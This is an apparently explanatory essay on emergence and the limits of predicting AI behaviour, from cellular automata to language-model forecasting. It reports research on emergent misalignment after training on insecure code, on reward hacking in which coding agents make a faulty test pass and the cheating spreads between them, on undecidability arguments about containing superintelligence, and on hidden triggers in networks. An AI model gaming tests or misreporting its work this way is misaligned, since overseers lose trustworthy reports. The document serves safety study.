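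Bedau argues that even an imaginary calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human weakness. A person can watch the R pentomino until it no longer surprises them, and it will still be weakly emergent. A machine can also surprise people without being weakly emergent. In the later paper *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau answers no, and mentions that his notion doesn't apply to typical Braitenberg vehicles, whose simple wiring misleads onlookers.

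Bedau's definition of weak emergence is hard to apply because it requires showing that no shortcut exists. For the R pentomino, he can only say that there is none "as far as anyone knows". Undecidability results rule out a general shortcut for all Life patterns, but one might still exist for this pattern. So the definition is about the machine, but the evidence for applying it is often just that nobody has found a shortcut. If somebody found one tomorrow, Bedau would have to say that the R pentomino had never been weakly emergent, while Ronald and colleagues could say that it had been emergent until then.

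Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the lack of a shortcut is not enough to make behaviour emergent, and that the system's large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by a full list. A screen of apparently random dots might take a long simulation to produce and still show no clear pattern. The ant's highway is compressible because "repeat this strip" describes all of it from the moment it begins. Compressible behaviour is also useful to a deployer, because anyone who has seen the pattern can say how it will continue, even if nobody could have derived it beforehand.

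Bedau's definition suggests an answer to Arkin's question. A Life grid is closed, so a simulation needs only its rule and starting state. A simulation of a robot in an office would also need a full description of the robot's surroundings, as with Simon's ant on the beach, so the robot's path can be unpredictable even if its coordination rule is simple. Arkin gave a similar answer, attributing the difficulty mainly to the world outside the robot, which is hard to model exactly.

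### Six robots in a circle

Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that emergence depends on the observer. They imagine someone who sees six evenly spaced objects moving round a circle at a steady speed. The objects may be parts of one rigid object, like ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate objects that an outside force carries round. They may be simple robots, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is in view, that turn one way when they detect a robot and the other way when they don't. Or they may run a controller that an engineer designed to form an evenly spaced circle.

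The motion is identical in all four cases, but Vega and Nowzari classify them differently. They find no emergence in the merry-go-round, "nominal" emergence in the objects moved by an outside force, and weak emergence in both kinds of robot. They use "weak" for any system in which each agent's motion depends on the others, a looser condition than Bedau's. Two observers with different beliefs about the mechanism will classify the same circular motion differently, and Vega and Nowzari conclude that the concept is ultimately subjective.

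The example supports the narrower conclusion that the observers disagree because they cannot see the mechanism. Once both know it, the classification depends on whether each robot responds to the others. Knowing this also helps predict what will happen if someone lifts one object out of the circle. Objects carried by an outside force will go on as before, but robots that steer by seeing one another may drift into a different formation.

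### Sudden abilities in language models

Language model researchers have used "emergent" in another sense, based on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and accuracy then rose steeply starting with the 13-billion-parameter version.

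Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has n steps, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of a fully correct answer is

A = pⁿ

With ten steps, a smooth rise in p gives the following results.

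| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises in step with p, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes this jump look even sharper. With p at 60 percent and a test of 100 problems, the model has a 55 percent chance of solving none of them, so the tester may well report that the ability is absent.

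Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting how many symbols separated each answer from the correct one, and the apparent jump in performance became a gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

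Later work supports part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring that gives partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, each copy either learned the skill or didn't, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump that was partly due to luck.

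The formula makes the jump less mysterious, but the jump can still matter to a deployer. A robot that needs ten correct steps to load a dishwasher is of little use if it gets only eight right, so the last column of the table is the one that matters to its owner. The formula helps her only if somebody has measured p and knows how fast it is rising.

### Training on bad code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) uses the word for a surprise unrelated to model size. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.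 On a wider set of questions they had chosen beforehand, about 6 percent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

The misaligned answers almost disappeared in a comparison model trained on examples with the same insecure code, but in which the user asked for it for a class on security. So the code alone didn't cause the misalignment, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered more.

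Betley and colleagues also measured how well experts anticipated this result. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than most anecdotes about surprise because the researchers didn't know the outcome, so hindsight could not bias them. But judging results that somebody else has written down is easier than thinking of them unaided, and Betley and colleagues themselves found theirs by accident.

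Some of the surprise has since faded. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside a model that they linked to morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models which learned to exploit faulty coding tests also misbehaved on other tasks. Telling the models during training that the exploits were acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehavior, as the comparison with the security class suggests it would. Developers now know to look for broad effects after narrow training, but they still have to run tests to learn how strong those effects are.

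### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of AI agents can behave in ways its members do not when alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent was a language model session with tools for reading files, writing code and running tests.

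Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told any agent that could not finish to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents counted as honest if they submitted correct code or reported the fault, and as cheating if they made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

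Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and marked it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, according to which code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

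Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the file had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so even a large experiment on one problem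 did not reliably predict behaviour on the next.

The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna alone, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating in this setting, but weaker evidence about how often cheating starts among agents doing real work.

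A test of one agent with no teammates would have missed the effect, but a developer could have roughly predicted it with little extra information. If each of 16 agents has a 7 percent chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 percent. Once its cheat appears in the file as accepted, the 94 percent figure applies to the agents that see it. A large share of such teams would therefore go from mostly honest to mostly cheating within a round. This is only a rough estimate, because it treats the agents as independent and combines figures from different experiments. A developer can measure the second figure without a team by showing a single agent a file with a planted cheat and counting how often it cheats. Vaid recommends evaluations in which agents see the graded work of others. It is hard to know which contexts to try, however, because a single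 sentence about acceptance can make so much difference.

### Which surprises last

In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested common salt as an example of emergence because, so far as he knew, nobody could deduce its behaviour from the properties of sodium and chlorine. *Definability in the Real Universe* (Cooper, 2011) recounts that quantum mechanics explained much of chemistry in the following years, and that the reputation of Broad's school never quite recovered. For the flocking birds and many of the sudden jumps in test scores, somebody also found a short account that connects the parts with the whole, and everyone else could then use it.

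Theory helps less when we already know the rule but not the input. No advance in robotics will let the office manager predict who will leave a chair in the aisle tonight, but she can still learn from repeated trials. Bedau makes this point with gliders, the small travelling patterns in the Game of Life. In general, nobody can say whether a particular random grid will soon produce one without running it. But people can run many grids and measure how often it happens, and that frequency works as a law for random grids. Likewise, the litter robot's 72 percent is a usable prediction for similar floors, even if its maker never finds out why it takes such strange paths.

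Surprises that come from a search for high scores, whether through evolution or training, are more persistent. People can explain each one afterwards, but the explanation covers only the loophole they have found. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with physicists supplying the energy formula. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the formula, and the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different law of physics. At that point they ended the collaboration.

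## Do mathematical results rule out prediction?

Nobody has found a way to predict what the R pentomino will become without simulating it, but somebody still might. Some researchers make a stronger claim about AI systems, that mathematics rules out predicting what they will do, no matter who tries or what computer they use. Their three arguments concern checking programs, agents that are smarter than the people watching them, and inferring a machine's future behaviour from its past. Each argument supports a narrower conclusion.

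### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, or "halt". Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, G, that reads the text of any program and applies the procedure to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G then runs for ever if the procedure predicts that the program halts, and stops if it predicts that the program runs for ever. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about G.

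Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to harm. They imagine a checker that reads any program and input and reports whether running the program will hurt people. For any program T and input I, they then construct a new program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

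HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts, so it does harm exactly when T halts. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. These properties include nearly everything people might want to know about what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs a command to enter the server room.

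Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person. This requires the extra assumption that the machine can run any program as part of its own operation, so that checking the machine means checking every program. They qualify the conclusion by noting that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile. A checker that is right nearly all the time may also be possible, since the theorem rules out only an error rate of zero.

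### One program instead of every program

The most common reply is that deployers don't need to check every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program but doesn't stop anyone from settling the question for a particular one. CSER also questions the extra assumption that a very capable system would run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build one that doesn't.

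The reply is correct, but a particular program can still be very hard to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians had not settled the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Test runs don't help, because nobody knows of an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

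Such programs are rare unless somebody writes one on purpose. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that a short test usually gave the right answer. This is weak evidence about a robot's software, which is not random, but it suggests that the theorem describes the worst cases rather than the typical ones. CSER warns, however, that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even if it is predictable in principle, and that its unintended consequences may be a serious risk.

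Fox also objects that Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it computes it. Two programs can give the same answers even if one takes a second and the other a year, so the theorem doesn't apply to properties that include a time limit. Fox argues that intelligence is probably such a property, because few people would call a chatbot intelligent if each reply took a year. Moral behaviour may be another, since a self-driving bus that deliberates for too long will crash before it chooses where to steer. Fox therefore thinks Alfonseca and colleagues haven't proven their other claim, that no procedure can recognise intelligent machines. But the objection doesn't show that such a procedure exists, and it does little to weaken the HaltHarm argument, which uses the halting problem directly instead of Rice's theorem.

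### Machines that always stop

HaltHarm is hard to judge because T may run forever. Anyone can find out whether HaltHarm does harm within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that long. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept Rice's theorem and therefore recommend building AI systems that always halt. Designers would start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method can produce an unlimited number of safe systems, but it doesn't help anyone judge a system that somebody else built another way.

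An ordinary neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a tester could in principle try them all and check each output with a "judge", a program that approves or rejects an output for a given input. This would show whether the network ever misbehaves. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

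Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any rejected output with a harmless default. The system then never produces an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody can predict what the network will propose. A judge that checks whether a number is between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that approves only movements that will hurt no one is difficult, because it has to predict what the people near the robot will do.

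Loops can also undo the guarantee. A language model writes one piece of text after another until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cap the length. An agent program may then call the model repeatedly, using each answer to decide on the next step. Even though each call halts, the agent may run forever, and a judge that checks single answers has not checked the whole sequence. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues point out that halting only makes it possible to decide whether a system is safe, and the system may still turn out to be unsafe.

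### Verification that is possible but too slow

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that the difficulty returns in other forms. He grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may be far too long to carry out. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to check.

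He also proves two results about more general guarantees. No procedure can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware. And if a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no procedure can decide in every case whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. The second result is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property "stays safe after the change". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

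The usual reply works here too, since a deployer has one robot on one computer and can freeze its policy. She could also allow updates and have someone check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion matters more for a system that rewrites itself while it works, because the new version acts before anyone checks it. For a frozen robot, the remaining obstacle is how long the search would take.

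Pérez-Acle shows that no method can always predict what a program will do much faster than running it. If programs may run for at most T steps, a checker can settle any question about them by running them for T steps. A checker could read the code instead, but someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes before the T steps are up, the program has time to make the prediction wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs, which is about as long as running them in isolation.

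A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, and declining is often acceptable. Pérez-Acle notes that a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes every program it has to admit and excludes every program it has to refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

Similar results exist for neural networks, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several. For networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need an exponentially growing amount of memory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) adds that checking whether a network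 has a hidden trigger that works on every input probably belongs to a harder class than the NP-complete problems. Großmann says that these are also worst-case results, and a given network may be easy to check.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on verification that would remain even with unlimited computing power. For any fixed verification system that never certifies something false, some cases contain more information than it can handle. Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given checker can't certify. The program searches for the checker's certificate that the program is safe, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and conclude that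 the program is safe. Every such checker misses some safe programs, but people may be able to prove by other means that those programs are safe.

### Vinge's principle

The argument about smarter agents, known as Vinge's principle, doesn't depend on the halting problem. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum, the principle is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in a domain too complicated for perfect play. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could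 not have predicted its moves without a computer's help.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even when its final goals are known.

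The proof rules out perfect prediction of every decision, but people can still predict many individual decisions. If a chess program has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can be better than chance. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

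The proof also depends on what counts as a person's own ability. If Deep Blue's program involves no chance, someone with a copy of it and a fast enough computer can predict its move by running the copy on the same position, without understanding chess any better. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman".

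Systems can also be unpredictable without being more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy quotes the point that a system can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people have trouble exploring. For example, the evolved programs that stopped replicating during tests were not smarter than the researcher who tested them.

### Predicting the winner but not the move

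Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would choose moves that led towards winning positions. Arbital uses an imaginary second program, RandomBlue, to show why this knowledge matters. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which is best, they might give each 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities.

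The spectator makes the same forecasts of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If a move looked unlikely, it is probably a good move the spectator missed when Deep Blue makes it, and probably a mistake when RandomBlue does. The spectator therefore predicts the winner from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, since nobody could do so from a list of likely moves.

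Yampolskiy cites a similar finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld about cellular automata, which are grids of cells like the Game of Life. They found that some automata are predictable when described more coarsely, even though there is no shortcut for predicting their details. Behaviour can therefore be weakly emergent in detail and still have features that people can forecast.

But a deployer can know that a system will reach its goal without knowing what else will happen on the way. In chess, this hardly matters because the rules allow only harmless moves. Yampolskiy points out that outside chess, countless paths lead to the same goal, and he considers most of them unsafe. For example, an office manager may be sure that a robot will have the floor clean by seven but not know whether it will push a stack of contracts into the bin.

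The forecast also requires knowing the system's goal and being confident of its skill. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but it still lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997. Users of a trained system often have to infer its goal and its beliefs about the world from its past behaviour.

### What past behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much observers can infer from an AI system's behaviour about what it will do after a known change in its surroundings. They assume that the system behaves as if it had a world model and that it picks the action that is best according to that model. Observers can see what the system does and what happens afterwards, but not the model.

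Many different internal models may fit everything the observers have seen. The system is weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one action because it is a bad choice under every model that fits, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all actions but one.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure also affects the result. The AI has learned exactly how both treatments work in its current patients. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level. The example has five equally common types of patient, whom no one can tell apart by looking. Each pair of results in the table lists treatment 0 first, then treatment 1. Models A and B are two that the AI might hold.

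| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug? | Results without the drug | Results with the drug, model A | Results with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | No | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | No | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | Yes | works / works | works / works | works / works |
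| 5 | No | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without the drug, both models predict the same results, so data from current patients can't show which one the AI uses. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with good blood pressure. Once the drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with model A predicts that treatment 1 will succeed in 0.8 of cases and treatment 0 in 0.2, so it picks treatment 1. An AI with model B predicts 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so it picks treatment 0. The observers can't rule out either treatment, so the AI is not even weakly predictable here.

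### When the past is enough

The observers could have reached this conclusion without constructing the two models. Let p be the share of current patients who already have good blood pressure, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The other patients, a share of 1 − p, have never shown what happens at that blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, it would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would work for all of them. If the treatments don't themselves affect blood pressure, observers can therefore rule out treatment 0 exactly when

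p·s₁ > p·s₀ + (1 − p)

This is a simple case of a more general theorem that Bellot and colleagues prove. In their example, p is 0.4, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0.5. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, the success rates in model B, so the condition fails. It fails whenever p is one half or less, even if treatment 1 has always worked and treatment 0 never has.

Prediction becomes possible when the new setting resembles most of the old cases. Suppose that 90 percent of current patients already have good blood pressure, and that treatment 1 works for 80 percent of them and treatment 0 for 50 percent. The left side is now 0.72 and the right side is 0.55, so the AI will not choose treatment 0. Because there are only two treatments, the AI is strongly predictable. Observers can also narrow the range of models by watching the AI in several settings, or by learning something about which factors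 cause which.

The basic theorem requires several assumptions. The AI must be right about the effects of each action in the original setting, which Bellot and colleagues call being "grounded". It must always choose the best action according to its model, and the observers must be able to see the score it maximises. They also need exact frequencies for every action, so the AI must have tried each one often enough. Finally, the AI must know about the change and take it into account. A frozen policy with no input for the second drug would keep using its old rule, so anyone who knew the rule could predict what it would do.

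Relaxing the assumptions generally makes prediction harder. In the original example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4, as in model B. If the AI's beliefs about its current patients may be slightly wrong, that maximum rises to about 0.55 under the error allowance that Bellot and colleagues chose. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, no data from the old setting can rule out any treatment.

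All this applies to observers who have only past behaviour as evidence. The hospital can get the missing evidence directly if it can test the AI on a few made-up patients who take the second drug. The theorem matters most for situations that nobody has thought to test or that would be too dangerous to stage.

### Which predictions each result limits

The results limit predictions of individual actions the most. Vinge's principle means that people without a computer's help can't foresee every move of a better player, and a system's past behaviour may be consistent with several actions in a new setting. Someone with a copy of the system can still run it on a given case to see what it does, but in an open environment they rarely know the exact case beforehand.

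An outcome such as the winner of a chess game can be predictable even if the moves are not. The halting problem limits predictions about outcomes that have no deadline. Pérez-Acle considers the requirement that a program eventually answers every request. No procedure can correctly identify all the programs that meet this requirement, or all those that break it, because a slow program looks the same as one that will never answer. By contrast, if the office manager asks for a clean floor by seven, she can at least check at seven whether the floor is clean.

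None of the three arguments prevents people from estimating rates. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* conjectures that, for many properties, calculating an exact rate over all possible inputs is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. Estimating the rate from a sample takes much less work, but the estimate applies only to settings like the one the sample came from. In the medical example, treatment 1 now succeeds in 60 percent of cases, but the same data are consistent with any rate from 40 to 100 percent once all the patients take the drug. Researchers have to measure how accurate such estimates are for real AI models.

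Rice's theorem mainly limits bound predictions, which are predictions about what a system will never do, because no single checker can establish this for every program. A deployer who wants a bound has to get it from the system's design, for example from a step counter or an output filter. Weak predictability provides a narrower bound, that the system will not choose a particular action in a particular new setting. This bound holds only if the assumptions about the system's goal and beliefs are true.

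## How well can developers forecast an AI model's behaviour before release?

Suppose the company that makes the cleaning robot puts a language model on its helpline, to answer customers who write in about jammed brushes and late parcels. The company is now the deployer of somebody else's model. It mostly wants a rate prediction, such as how many bad answers to expect in a year. The model's developer can run tests before release, but people will use the model far more often than anyone can test it. If a fault occurs at random in 1 of every 100,000 replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

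1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Number of replies | Chance of at least one fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A fault can be rare enough that a developer will probably not see it in 1,000 test replies, yet common enough that it will almost certainly appear in a million replies to customers. Testing can also miss much more common faults, just as a robot that sometimes spills its tank can go 300 nights without a spill. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be three in 1,000, or roughly 3,000 failures in the first million uses.

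The formula treats all queries alike, but real faults tend to cluster on certain kinds of query. This clustering makes faults easy to miss in a small test, though forecasters can measure it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same query can get different replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared in any test. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to that query will show the behaviour.

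An AI model might occasionally answer customers in rhyme, which is harmless. It might rhyme once in a billion replies to a request for a serial number, but once in 10,000 replies to "cheer me up, my mop is broken". A tester who tries each message once will probably see no rhymes, so the two messages will look equally unlikely to produce one. Their elicitation probabilities, the chances that each message produces a rhyme, show that the mop message is much more likely to do so.

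Much of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecaster needs to know how high these get as more questions arrive. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n reaches. A test with 900 questions cannot measure Q(90,000) directly. But extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, implies that the top ends of many different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape for which

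−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which turns the curve into a straight line when plotted against log n, then fit the line and extend it.

To illustrate the extension with made-up numbers, suppose that 900 questions are ranked by how often they produce a rhyme. The tenth-highest, which represents about one question in 90, produces one once in a million replies (10⁻⁶), and the highest once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that each further tenfold increase in questions will shrink it by the same proportion.

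| How rare the question is | Exponent | Chance that a reply rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 900 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 9,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 90,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

No question in the test produced a rhyme more often than once in 10,000 replies. Among 90,000 questions, however, the developer should expect the one most likely to produce a rhyme to do so about once in 60 replies.

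Developers can use the same curve to forecast the share of questions that will produce rhymes more than half the time. They can also use it to forecast the chance of at least one rhyme when every question gets one reply. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of question i. It can be high even if each question is very unlikely to produce a rhyme. If 90,000 questions each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one rhyme is about 59 percent.

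Jones and colleagues tested the method on more serious behaviour. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to draw out instructions for making the substance. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful reply from the probabilities that the tested model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value.

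Across all the test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, that share was 72 percent. The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

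Forecasts were more accurate for less hostile queries. Jones and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions that each included a bad option, such as seeking more power, and varied the standing instructions that a deployer might write for it. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool. It is not true for a helpline if the company launches a new product, or if customers discover that the model can write rhymes and start asking for them. The method also depends on only ten values, so an unlucky sample of 900 queries can shift the whole line. The largest experiments reached hundreds of thousands of queries,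 whereas popular models answer billions.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer whose earlier model is in use has a large supply of realistic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations stripped of details that identify the user. They keep each conversation up to that message, delete the old model's reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one.

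An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Next, another model grades every reply against fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

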